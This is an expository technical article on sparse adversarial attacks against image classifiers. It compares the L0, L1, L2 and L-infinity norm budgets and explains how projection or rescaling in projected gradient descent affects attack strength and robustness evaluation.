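# Sparse adversarial perturbations and the effect of forcing attacks onto a fixed norm budget

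## Sparse perturbations, norm budgets and projected gradient descent

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class; the class with the highest score is its prediction. An adversarial perturbation is a change an attacker makes to those values to turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, although a person would still give the image its original label. Most research concerns perturbations that change nearly every pixel by an amount too small to notice. A sparse perturbation changes only a few pixels, often drastically.

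Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, repeatedly changes the input to increase the classifier's error, then forces the total change back within a size limit. This works well for spread-out changes but often badly for sparse ones, largely because of how size is measured.

### Four measures of size

The perturbation is a vector δ with one entry for each number in the image. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 1, so a perturbation of a two-pixel image has six entries. The table compares two such perturbations.

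| Norm | What it measures | δ = (0.6, 0, −0.3, 0, 0.2, 0) | All six entries changed by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (entries) | Number of changed entries | 3 | 6 |
| L1 | Sum of absolute changes | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | √0.49 = 0.7 | √0.24 ≈ 0.49 |
| L-infinity | Largest single change | 0.6 | 0.2 |

By L0 and L1 the first perturbation is the smaller of the two, and by L2 and L-infinity it is the larger. (L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling a vector leaves the count as it was, but the name has stuck.)

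The first perturbation changes three entries but only two pixels, because the first and third entries are the red and blue channels of the same pixel. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count a colour pixel once if any of its channels changes. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, do the same and regard sparsity in pixels as more meaningful than sparsity in separate entries. Unless stated otherwise, L0 therefore means the number of changed pixels, and a limit of 20 pixels lets an attacker change up to 60 entries.

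The largest norm that a perturbation may have is its budget, written ε, or k for a number of pixels. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the common budgets for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, as 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. Turning one black pixel white has a norm of 1 in L-infinity, about 1.73 in L2 and 3 in L1. This change uses a quarter of the L1 budget but exceeds the other two, so tests under L2 or L-infinity at these budgets never include it.

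### Where sparse changes arise

Croce and Hein describe an L0 attack as a test of how a model copes with failed pixels, or with a large change in one place, such as a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard imagine raindrops that reflect the sun on a stop sign, and scattered flowers that lead a drone to spray pesticide on the wrong part of a field. These examples are illustrative and were not tested. Zhong and Liu mention broken pixels in LED screens and stickers on road signs, relying on earlier work for both. Their own test on traffic signs was digital. Changing at most 600 pixels in each 224 by 224 image, about 1.2% of the total, lowered an ordinarily trained model's accuracy from 99.9% to 0.3%.

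In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier return the attackers' chosen label in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. Unlike a classifier, a detector must find the sign in a wider scene as well as label it, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that such signs did not fool detectors of the time. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites that result and puts the sticker on the camera instead of the object.

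A sticker only roughly matches an L0 budget, because it covers one connected area and changes in light or viewing angle alter all the other pixels too. Physical attacks like this are a reason to care about concentrated changes, but we can't infer from them how many changes to freely chosen pixels a given model can withstand.

### The attacker's problem and one step of PGD

A loss function turns the quality of a prediction into one number, which is high when the model gives the right label little support. For a clean image x with label y, an attacker who can inspect the model looks for the δ that solves

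maximise loss(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

The second condition, the box constraint, is that every value of the altered image must stay between 0 and 1. This hardly matters for a faint change across the whole image, but it can determine whether a sparse attack succeeds. Modas and colleagues tested an L1 attack that ignored the constraint on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attack succeeded on almost every image while changing 0.037% of the pixels on average. When they clipped the altered values to the valid range, the success rate fell to 13%.

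Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for an adversarial perturbation in small steps, usually starting from a random one. It increases the loss, although its name comes from minimisation problems. One iteration runs as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image. The gradient has one number per entry: the rate at which the loss rises as that entry increases.
2. Turn the gradient into a step, usually along the steepest direction, meaning the step of a given norm that raises the linearised loss most. Under L-infinity every entry moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
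3. Project the result, that is, replace it by the nearest allowed point in Euclidean distance.
4. Check the prediction. If it is still correct, go back to the first step, up to a maximum number of iterations.

Suppose three entries have clean values (0.50, 0.99, 0.20), with an L-infinity budget of 0.03 and a step size of 0.02. The current perturbation is (0.02, 0, −0.02) and the gradient is (1.4, 0.3, −0.8). A step along the gradient's signs gives (0.04, 0.02, −0.04). The first and third entries now exceed the budget, so projection cuts them to 0.03 and −0.03. The second is within budget but would raise the image value to 1.01, so the box constraint cuts it to 0.01. The next iteration starts from (0.03, 0.01, −0.03). Projection has shortened the step, but every entry still moves in the direction of its gradient.

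Adversarial training runs this loop during model training. For each batch of images, an attack produces perturbed versions, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on them. The attack has to be fast because it runs at every update. Zhong and Liu allow theirs 20 iterations during training, compared with 10,000 during evaluation. The attack also has to be strong within those few iterations, since the model is trained only on the perturbations it finds.

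### Why L2 and L-infinity became the usual tests

Zhong and Liu attribute the dominance of L2 and L-infinity to convexity, which makes both theory and algorithms easier. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a search can move gradually from any allowed perturbation to any other. Projection is also simple. Without the box constraint, L-infinity projection clips each entry separately, and L2 projection scales down an overlong perturbation so that its length equals the budget.

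Convexity can't be the whole explanation, because the L1 ball (the set of all perturbations within an L1 budget) is convex too. Yet in 2021 Croce and Hein observed in *Mind the Box* that PGD still had no standard form for L1. Projecting onto the L1 ball takes more work, and earlier versions of the attack had only approximated the combined effect of the budget and the limits on pixel values. The preference for L2 and L-infinity persists. For example, *USAD* (2026), a preprint on detecting adversarial inputs, reports its main experiments under those two norms and leaves L0 and L1 attacks to an appendix.

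The L0 set is not convex. With a budget of one pixel, for example, one perturbation can change only the first pixel and another only the second, but their midpoint changes both pixels and exceeds the budget. In general, the set consists of one flat piece for every possible support (the set of pixels that a perturbation changes). With a budget of 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, there are more than 10^41 pieces, and any two of them meet only at perturbations that change fewer than 20 pixels.

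Finding the smallest number of pixels that changes a prediction is NP-hard, as Modas and colleagues note, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Projecting onto the set of valid images with at most k changed pixels is easier, and Croce and Hein gave a fast, exact method in 2019. It clips every pixel to the allowed range, ranks the pixels by how much keeping each one's change reduces the distance to the point being projected, and restores all but the top k to their original values.

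Researchers usually avoid the L0 problem by using the L1 norm instead, which keeps the set of allowed perturbations convex and still allows concentrated changes. But the L1 norm doesn't require perturbations to be sparse. With the CIFAR-10 budget of 12, an attacker can turn four black pixels white or change all 3,072 entries by about 0.004, roughly one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file. Zhong and Liu point to earlier experiments in which a collection of L1 attacks fooled models using non-sparse perturbations that an attack with deliberately sparse steps had missed.

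In an unreviewed preprint, *How Much Do L1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the L1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single entry. They tested 18 combinations of three L1 attacks and several ordinarily trained models, and for each combination picked the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success. The median retention was 97%, which partly reflects that selection rule. Stronger evidence is that a cap of 32/255 or lower met the rule in every combination, and that the median size of the largest change fell by 80%. The effect of a cap varied more on adversarially trained models. So a successful L1 attack need not be sparse, at least against ordinarily trained models.

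### What an attack's failure means

PGD is a fixed-budget attack, which accepts any misclassification within a perturbation limit set in advance. A minimum-norm attack such as SparseFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. With perfect searches the two would agree, because a fixed-budget attack would succeed exactly when the smallest adversarial perturbation fits the budget. Real searches are imperfect, so converting one kind of result into the other is risky. SparseFool does not strictly limit the number of pixels it changes, and Zhong and Liu report that its performance drops drastically when they project its output onto a given L0 budget.

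Robust accuracy is the percentage of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attack. Attack success rate is the percentage of correctly classified inputs that the attack makes the model misclassify. Shirian and colleagues also exclude inputs that the model misclassified before the attack, but Zhong and Liu define the success rate as one minus robust accuracy, which counts those inputs as successes.

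Both figures depend on the attack as well as on the model. Zhong and Liu tested a network that other researchers had adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations, and which classified 92.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. With a budget of 20 pixels, its robust accuracy was 49.4% under SparseFool, 26.9% under PGD0 (a version of PGD that projects onto the L0 set) and 5.9% under sparse-AutoAttack (sAA). sAA combines three attacks, two based on gradients and one on random search, and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Compared with sAA, running only SparseFool would have overstated the network's robust accuracy more than eightfold. Part of that gap reflects SparseFool's different aim, but PGD0 uses the same fixed budget as sAA and still overstates robust accuracy more than fourfold.

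A failed attack therefore shows only that one search found no adversarial example. Robust accuracy measured under any attack is an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack might lower it. Establishing a lower bound requires proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction.

Weak searches are especially unreliable under gradient masking, where a model's gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial inputs that exist. Zhong and Liu trained one model on sparse perturbations from their own gradient-based attack, Sparse-PGD. The model's robust accuracy was about 76% under Sparse-PGD but 36.2% under Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients. Many inputs that withstood Sparse-PGD therefore had adversarial versions that changed no more than 20 pixels.

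There are two explanations for why such a search fails. Zhong and Liu blame the non-convex L0 set, because projecting onto it often turns an update far from the gradient direction. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, attributes the failure to accepting every step, whether or not it raises the loss. Changing a whole pixel is a large enough step that the gradient can predict its effect badly, so an attack that doesn't check the loss may move to a worse perturbation and continue from it. On either account, a sparse attack can fail even when its budget is adequate. A failed attack alone therefore doesn't establish whether the budget is too small for any adversarial input to exist or the method of enforcing the budget kept the search from finding one.

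## Theory: the steepest direction under each norm

The norm affects a PGD iteration even before the projection, because it determines which step is steepest. Under an L-infinity or L2 budget, that step changes nearly every entry of the input, while under an L1 budget it changes only one.

For a small step δ from the current image, the loss rises by roughly w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …, where w is the gradient of the loss at that image and the sum runs over all entries. This approximation is called the linearised loss, and the sum is the step's predicted gain. The steepest direction is the one that gives the largest predicted gain within the budget ε. The box constraint, introduced later, changes the steepest direction for L1.

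### One derivation for each norm

Under the L-infinity norm, each entry can change by up to ε independently of the others. Entry i adds most to the gain when it moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which contributes ε|wᵢ|. The steepest step is therefore ε·sign(w), which moves every entry with a nonzero gradient by ε, however small that gradient is. The total gain is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients.

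Under L2, the gain equals the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. The budget limits the length of δ to ε, so the best δ points the same way as w. The step is εw/‖w‖₂, so each entry moves in proportion to its gradient, and the gain is ε‖w‖₂.

Under L1, all entries share one budget, ε. A unit of change uses the same amount of budget in every entry and yields a gain of |wᵢ| in entry i, so the whole budget goes to the entry with the largest absolute gradient. The gain is ε·max|wᵢ|. If several entries tie for the largest absolute gradient, any split of the budget among them gives the same gain.

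For the gradient (3, 2, 1, 1) and a budget of 1 in each norm, the L-infinity step is (1, 1, 1, 1), the L2 step is about (0.77, 0.52, 0.26, 0.26) and the L1 step is (1, 0, 0, 0). Their gains are 7, 3.87 and 3. The L-infinity gain is the largest because a budget of 1 allows far more change in L-infinity than in L1, so it doesn't show that L-infinity attacks are the strongest.

### From dense to sparse as p falls

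The L1, L2 and L-infinity norms belong to one family, ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with L-infinity as the limit for large p. For any p strictly between 1 and infinity, the steepest step is

δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ) · (|wᵢ| / ‖w‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) derived this formula with Lagrange multipliers in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives a shorter proof using Hölder's inequality, which bounds the predicted gain by ‖δ‖ₚ‖w‖_q. A step reaches this bound only if its signs match those of the gradient and |δᵢ|ᵖ is proportional to |wᵢ|^q. Taking the p-th root makes |δᵢ| proportional to |wᵢ|^(q/p) = |wᵢ|^(1/(p−1)), and the budget fixes the constant of proportionality.

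The exponent 1/(p−1) controls how much the step concentrates on the largest gradient entries. It is 0 for L-infinity, so the sizes of the entries have no effect, and 1 for L2. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, which magnifies every difference in size between entries. The table shows the effect for the gradient (3, 2, 1, 1).

| p | Exponent | First entry's change relative to the second's | First entry's share of the total change |
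|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 43% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 60% |
| 1.25 | 4 | 5.1 | 82% |
| 1.1 | 10 | 58 | 98% |
| 1 (limit) | Unbounded | Unbounded | 100% |

For every p above 1, each entry with a non-zero gradient still moves a little. Exact zeros appear only at p = 1.

The gradient also affects how much the choice of norm matters. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) measure a gradient's concentration by the ratio (‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂)², which estimates how many entries contribute substantially. It ranges from 1, when only one entry is nonzero, to the number of entries d, when all have the same absolute value. Dividing it by d and taking the square root gives the cosine of the angle between the L2 and L-infinity steps. For (3, 2, 1, 1), the ratio is 49/15, or about 3.3 out of 4, and the angle is about 25 degrees.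 If only one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 entries had a nonzero gradient, the L2 step would coincide with the L1 step and make an angle of about 89 degrees with the L-infinity step.

### Early uses of the L1 step

In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) wanted a general method of adversarial training that left the choice of norm open. They presented the L-infinity step, already in use as the fast gradient sign method, alongside its L2 and L1 counterparts, and noted that the L1 ball gives a sparse perturbation that changes one or a few entries. On MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, they showed several images that a network with 99.09% test accuracy misclassified after the L1 step changed a single pixel. They did not report a success rate for these single-pixel changes.

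The L1 step did worse as a source of training data. Shaham and colleagues collected 1,203 MNIST images that the original network misclassified once a step under one of the three norms had perturbed them. A network retrained with L1 steps classified 33.8% of these images correctly, compared with 76.6% for L2 and 80.0% for L-infinity. Because the images included all three kinds of perturbation, these figures don't measure resistance to sparse changes in particular.

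Lyu and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect little from L1 training. Under a linear approximation of the loss, training on the steepest step is equivalent to adding a penalty equal to the predicted increase in the loss from that step. For L1, that increase is ε times the largest absolute gradient entry, so the penalty acts on one direction at a time. They found this unappealing and ran their main experiments with L2.

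Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, accounted for the limits on pixel values in the L1 step. They attacked networks that play Atari games, choosing each action from the last four screen images. Their L1 attack goes through the entries in decreasing order of absolute gradient and pushes each to its highest or lowest possible value until the budget runs out. In Pong, this step drew a fake ball below the real one, and the network missed the real ball and lost the point.

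Huang and colleagues report that for the same ε, L1 attacks lowered game scores the most. This is partly because of how they matched the budgets. They set each budget to the norm of a perturbation that changes all d entries by ε, which is ε in L-infinity, ε√d in L2 and εd in L1. Any perturbation within the L-infinity budget then also fits the L2 budget, and any within the L2 budget fits the L1 budget, so a perfect L1 attack could never do worse than the other two. With 28,224 entries and ε = 0.001, the L1 budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 entries from black to white.

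### The steepest L1 step inside the box

The plain L1 step puts the whole budget on one pixel value. With the CIFAR-10 budget of 12, that means a change of 12, but a pixel value can change by at most 1, so at least eleven twelfths of the step has no effect.

In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein therefore asked which step has the largest predicted gain when it must satisfy both the L1 budget and the box constraint. Their Proposition 2.2 gives the answer. Let zᵢ be the room that entry i has to move in the direction of its gradient: 1 − xᵢ if the gradient is positive and xᵢ if it is negative. Then:

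1. Sort the entries by absolute gradient, largest first.
2. Move each entry to its limit, which uses up zᵢ of the budget.
3. When the remaining budget is smaller than the next entry's room, spend what is left on that entry.
4. Leave all other entries unchanged.

This is the same filling rule that Huang and colleagues had described in words. It is optimal because any other allocation leaves some budget unspent or on an entry with a smaller gradient while one with a larger gradient still has room, and moving that budget over can only raise the gain. (The proposition as printed has the sorting condition backwards, which would fill the smallest gradients first. The proof sorts in decreasing order.)

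The gradient is again (3, 2, 1, 1), the room to move is (0.5, 0.4, 1, 1) and the L1 budget is 1. The box-aware step moves the first entry by 0.5, the second by 0.4 and the third by the remaining 0.1. The table compares this step with three simpler ones. Rescaling a step means multiplying all of it by one number so that its L1 norm equals the budget.

| Step | Change to each entry | Budget used | Predicted gain |
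|---|---|---|---|
| Box-aware | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0) | 1 | 2.4 |
| Gradient, rescaled | (0.43, 0.29, 0.14, 0.14) | 1 | 2.14 |
| Sign of the gradient, rescaled | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1 | 1.75 |
| Single entry, clipped | (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Without the box, the single-entry step would have the largest gain, 3. Clipping halves that gain and puts the step last, behind even the sign step, which ignores gradient size. Exact projection gives the same result, because the nearest allowed point to (1, 0, 0, 0) is also (0.5, 0, 0, 0), which leaves half the budget unused.

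The simpler steps could rank differently with other numbers. For example, the single-entry step would beat the rescaled gradient if the first entry had more than about 0.71 of room. No allowed step can have a larger predicted gain than the box-aware step, so only its rank is guaranteed.

An L0 budget limits only the number of entries changed, so the best entries to change are those with the largest product of gradient and room to move. In the example, these products are 1.5, 0.8, 1 and 1. An attacker limited to two entries should change the first and either the third or the fourth, and skip the second despite its larger gradient. If the budget counts colour pixels, each pixel is ranked by the sum of the products for its three channels.

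### How many entries the box-aware step changes

No entry can change by more than 1, so a box-aware step with an L1 budget of 12 changes at least 12 entries. Proposition 2.3 in *Mind the Box* gives the expected number, assuming that pixel values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The distance each entry can move before it reaches the edge of the box is then also uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the gradient's sign. The step changes as many entries as it takes for these distances to add up to ε.

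Let S_m be the total room of the first m entries in the sorted order. The step needs more than m entries exactly when S_m falls short of ε, so

expected number = P(S₀ < ε) + P(S₁ < ε) + … + P(S_{d−1} < ε).

Two ranges of m give a lower bound. When m is at most ε, the sum S_m cannot exceed ε, so the probability is 1. When m is between ε and 2ε, the median of S_m is m/2, which is at most ε, so the probability is at least one half. With ε = 12, the first range has 13 terms (m from 0 to 12) and the second has 12, so the total is at least 13 + 12/2 = 19 entries.

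Croce and Hein state the bound in two forms, apparently because of a misprint. The proposition has (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, where the brackets mean rounding down, and the discussion after it has (⌊3ε⌋ − 1)/2. The proof establishes the version with the plus sign, which gives 18.5 for ε = 12, slightly looser than 19 because of the rounding. The version with the minus sign gives 17.5, which is still a true lower bound but a weaker one.

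The actual expectation is higher. For ε = 12 and 3,024 entries, Croce and Hein compute 24.67, and find numerically that the expectation exceeds 2ε over a reasonable range of budgets. This is because an entry has half a unit of room on average, so 12 units fill about 24 entries, and the last entry usually has more room than the step needs, which adds about two thirds of an entry to the count.

Real images don't satisfy the uniformity assumption. If every value were mid-grey, each entry would have exactly 0.5 of room and the step would change 24 entries. If every value were pure black or white, each entry would have either a full unit of room or none, and the step would change 12. The result is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate. Under the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the steepest L1 step on typical images changes clearly more than one entry but at most a few dozen, fewer than 1% of the total.

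### Choosing a norm for each pixel

All the steps so far use one norm for the whole image. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022 preprint) chooses among the L1, L2 and L-infinity steps separately for each pixel, since different pixels may be vulnerable to different kinds of change.

At each iteration the attack computes all three steps, using a version of the L1 step that spreads its budget over several entries. Because trying every assignment of steps to pixels would take far too long, the attack gives each pixel three adjustable weights and adds up the three steps in those proportions. It adjusts the weights by gradient ascent on the actual loss, 17 times per iteration in the main experiments, then keeps only the step with the largest weight at each pixel. It projects the pixels in groups, so that those assigned to L1 together satisfy the L1 budget, and likewise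 for the other two norms.

The theory of steepest directions gives little guidance for this choice. At any entry, each of the three steps either follows the gradient's sign or leaves the entry unchanged, so on the linearised loss the largest move would always be best. A smaller move can be better only because the true loss is not linear. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that no theory supports their combination and rely on experiments.

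A CIFAR-10 model trained to withstand attacks in all three norms had a robust accuracy of 26.0% under their attack and 44.1% under the best single-norm attack, a version of AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks. The comparison is uneven because their attack gives each group of pixels its own budget. One perturbation can change a single entry by 1 and a thousand others by 0.03 each, which exceeds the L1, L2 and L-infinity budgets of 12, 0.5 and 0.03. Each single-norm attack had to stay within one of those budgets.

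On models trained only against L-infinity, the Multiple Perturbation Attack left robust accuracies of 20.7% to 21.3%, while AutoAttack under the L1 budget alone left 7.1% to 10.7%. The Multiple Perturbation Attack could have assigned all pixels to L1, so it could use every perturbation available to AutoAttack as well as others. It still missed adversarial inputs that AutoAttack found.

### A theory of single steps on a linear loss

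The derivations above are exact for the linearised loss, but their accuracy for a real network depends on how quickly the gradient changes along the step. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* measured how far CIFAR-10 networks departed from their linear approximation as perturbations grew in L2 length. Adversarially trained networks stayed close to linear up to about the perturbation size used in training, even in adversarial directions, while an ordinarily trained network was much less linear. This supports applying the theory to small, spread-out input perturbations on robust models, but the evidence doesn't extend to turning a black pixel white, which exceeds the usual L2 budget.

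An attack can go beyond the linear approximation by evaluating the gradient at the perturbed image instead of the starting point. Mehouachi and Jabari show that if the loss is convex within the ball, the best perturbation satisfies the general-p formula with the gradient taken at the resulting image. An attack can search for this perturbation by applying the formula repeatedly. For L2, they prove that this converges if the loss curves little relative to the size of its gradient. They restrict their formula to p ≥ 2, so the result doesn't cover L1.

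The steepest L1 step is likely to be unstable. If the two largest gradient entries are 3 and 2.9, a slight change in either can move the whole budget from one entry to the other, whereas the L2 step would barely change. The box-aware step is less extreme because it spreads the budget over more entries, but entries near the cut-off can still switch between a large change and none.

The best single step is also not necessarily the best step to repeat. If the loss were linear, one box-aware step would solve the attacker's whole problem, and PGD would not need to iterate. Real losses curve, so a step that changes many entries early on may lead to a better final perturbation than one with a higher predicted gain. Croce and Hein did not use the box-aware step in their own attack. They judged that changing about 2ε entries at a time would make progress too slow for the usual number of iterations,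 so they began with much denser updates.

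## Theory: what projection and rescaling do to a sparse step

Once a perturbation reaches its budget, most steps that raise the loss take it over the limit, and the attack has to bring it back by rescaling, projecting onto the L1 ball, or projecting onto the L0 set. All three shrink the perturbation, but they have very different effects on a sparse one.

### Three ways back to the budget

Let v be the perturbation after the step, with d entries. Ignore the box constraint at first.

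Rescaling to an L1 budget ε multiplies all of v by ε/‖v‖₁, so every entry shrinks by the same percentage. Projection onto the L1 ball shrinks every entry by the same amount instead. It subtracts one threshold θ from each absolute value, sets to zero whatever would fall below zero, and keeps the signs:

new vᵢ = sign(vᵢ) · max(|vᵢ| − θ, 0).

Projection shrinks every entry that stays nonzero by the same amount because it minimises the sum of squared changes. If it shrank one of these entries more than another, moving a little of the reduction from the first to the second would lower that sum.

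In *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions*, Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2008) find the threshold θ by sorting the absolute values from largest to smallest. If ρ entries stay nonzero, then θ = (sum of the ρ largest values − ε)/ρ, and ρ is the largest number for which the ρ-th value exceeds the θ this formula gives. Sorting takes O(d log d) time. They also give a randomised method that avoids sorting and takes O(d) time on average.

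Projection onto the L0 set leaves the k largest changes unchanged and sets the rest to zero. *Linear Inverse Problems with Norm and Sparsity Constraints* (2015) calls this hard thresholding and calls L1 projection soft thresholding. The table shows the results of applying all three operations to the same perturbation, with L0 counted over individual entries.

| Operation | Result for v = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) | Cost |
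|---|---|---|
| Rescaling to an L1 budget of 1 | (0.53, 0.29, 0.12, 0.06) | O(d) |
| Projection onto the L1 ball, budget 1 | (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) | O(d log d), or O(d) on average |
| Projection onto the L0 set, k = 2 | (0.9, 0.5, 0, 0) | O(d log d) by sorting |

Speed is a poor reason to prefer rescaling, since sorting the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image takes little time compared with computing a gradient through a large network. Rescaling also can't enforce an L0 budget, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which entries are nonzero.

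### A dense step meets a sparse perturbation

Suppose the L1 budget is 1 and the current perturbation is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, …), which uses all of it. A step that adds 0.001 to each of 1,000 zero entries doubles the L1 norm to 2, even though no single entry changes much.

All 1,002 entries stay nonzero under projection, so the threshold is (2 − 1)/1,002, or about 0.000998. The two large changes become 0.599 and 0.399, and each new change shrinks from 0.001 to about 0.000002. Together the new changes take up 0.2% of the budget, so projection removes nearly all of the dense step. Rescaling halves every entry, which reduces the large changes to 0.3 and 0.2 and each new change to 0.0005. The new changes then take up half of the budget, leaving only half for the two large ones.

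Neither outcome is always the right one. If the step followed the gradient, then the two large entries had a gradient of zero, and on a linear loss the attacker should indeed move the whole budget to the new entries. Rescaling gets halfway there in one iteration. Projection would take about 600, because its threshold is an amount per entry and the step moved each entry by very little. (With a step of 1 per entry, it would move the whole budget at once.)

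But large changes usually come from large gradients. Suppose instead that the gradient is 10 at the two changed entries and 1 at the other thousand, so that the step adds 0.01 to each of the two and 0.001 to each of the rest. Projection now removes all the new changes and returns exactly (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, …), which is already one of the best perturbations within the budget, with a predicted gain of 10. Rescaling gives about (0.302, 0.203, 0.0005, …), with a predicted gain of 5.5. So a gradient step followed by rescaling has made the perturbation much worse, even though the loss is linear.

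### Where repeated steps end up

One bad iteration might not matter if later ones repaired it. With rescaling they don't.

Take a linear loss with gradient w. Each iteration adds αw, where α is the step size, and rescales the result to the L1 budget ε whenever it is over. Since rescaling multiplies everything by one number, the perturbation after any number of iterations is a multiple of the starting perturbation plus a multiple of w. Each iteration adds more of w and never more of the starting perturbation, so the weight of w relative to the start grows without limit. The attack therefore settles on

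δ = εw/‖w‖₁,

which is a multiple of the gradient. Its predicted gain is ε‖w‖₂²/‖w‖₁, while the best L1 perturbation has a gain of ε·max|wᵢ|. The two are equal only if all the nonzero gradient entries have the same absolute value. If the 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 image followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the rescaled perturbation would reach about a third of the best gain. With the box constraint and a budget of 12 it would reach about two fifths, because the attacker could no longer put the whole budget on one entry.

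Projection reaches the best point. The iterations below start from zero and use the gradient (3, 2, 1, 1), a budget of 1 and a step size of 0.1.

| Iteration | Gradient steps with projection | Gradient steps with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.43, 0.29, 0.14, 0.14) |
| 3 | (0.625, 0.325, 0.025, 0.025) | No change |
| 4 | (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) | No change |
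| 5 | (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0) | No change |
| 10 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | No change |

From the fifth iteration on, each step adds 0.3 to the first entry and 0.2 to the second, and projection subtracts 0.25 from both. The first entry therefore gains 0.05 per iteration and the second loses 0.05. If the second gradient entry were 2.9 instead of 2, these changes would be only 0.005 per iteration, so the attack could need far more iterations to finish. The delay would matter little, though, because the two entries would be almost equally useful.

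More generally, when the perturbation is at its budget and its signs match those of the gradient, a small step followed by projection makes a zero entry nonzero only if its absolute gradient exceeds the average absolute gradient of the entries that remain nonzero. Whether projection admits a new entry therefore depends on how its gradient compares with other gradients, as the L1 problem requires.

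Rescaling is therefore more objectionable than projection. Projection can remove most of a dense step and slow progress, but more iterations or a larger step size can remedy this. On a linear loss, an attack that rescales after each gradient step converges to the wrong point, and neither remedy helps.

This argument applies to steps along the gradient. Other steps give different results, as the next table shows for the same gradient and budget, starting from zero and without the box constraint.

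| Step | Final gain with rescaling | Final gain with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.14 | 3 |
| Sign of the gradient | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Largest gradient entry only | 3 | 3 |

Rescaling works on a linear loss if each step is already as sparse as the optimal step under an L1 constraint. The best entry then keeps growing while earlier changes shrink geometrically, though they never reach exactly zero.

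L1 projection does not make sign (L-infinity) steps suitable for an L1 attack, because it can cancel them exactly. Suppose the perturbation is at its budget and every nonzero entry has the same sign as its gradient. A sign step then raises every absolute value by α, and projection subtracts α from each, which returns the perturbation to where it started regardless of the sizes of the gradient entries. An L1 attack therefore needs both a suitable step and a suitable way to return to the budget.

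On a curved loss, the gradient changes as the perturbation moves, but the attacks can still be compared by where they would stop. Gradient steps with rescaling stop when the perturbation is a positive multiple of the gradient at the perturbed image. This is the condition for a maximum on the surface of an L2 ball, so the attack enforces an L1 budget but optimises as if the constraint were L2. Gradient steps with L1 projection stop on the surface of the ball only when every changed entry has the largest absolute gradient in the image and the matching sign, which is the corresponding condition for an L1 ball.

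An attack that rescales may still succeed, because any misclassification counts and Shirian and colleagues found that L1 attacks on ordinarily trained models seldom need concentrated changes. The weakness matters most on models that only concentrated changes can fool, where overestimating robust accuracy also does the most damage.

### Why L2 attacks can rescale

The nearest point on an L2 ball to a point outside it lies on the straight line to the centre, so rescaling is the same as projection under L2. The convergence argument above still holds, except that repeated gradient steps now settle on εw/‖w‖₂, which lies in the steepest direction for L2 and is the best point for a linear loss. If a programmer takes a correct L2 attack and changes only the norm in the rescaling formula from L2 to L1, the resulting attack respects its budget but converges to the wrong point.

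Rescaling after a dense step also shrinks the existing perturbation much less under L2 than under L1. Adding 0.001 to 1,000 untouched entries of (0.6, 0.4, 0, …) raises the L2 norm from 0.7211 to 0.7218, and rescaling back shrinks every entry by about 0.1%. The same step doubled the L1 norm. An L2 attack can therefore make small changes all over the image and keep almost all of the perturbation it has already built up.

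### Locked supports under L0

Suppose an attack on a greyscale image has a budget of k = 2 pixels. It has changed one pixel by 0.9 and another by 0.8, and the gradient at both is now zero. At a third pixel, each step adds 0.3. After the step the changes are (0.9, 0.8, 0.3), and projection keeps the two largest and resets the third to zero. Every later step repeats this, so the third pixel's change never accumulates and the support stays locked to the first two pixels, unless the gradient changes or a single step moves the third pixel by more than 0.8.

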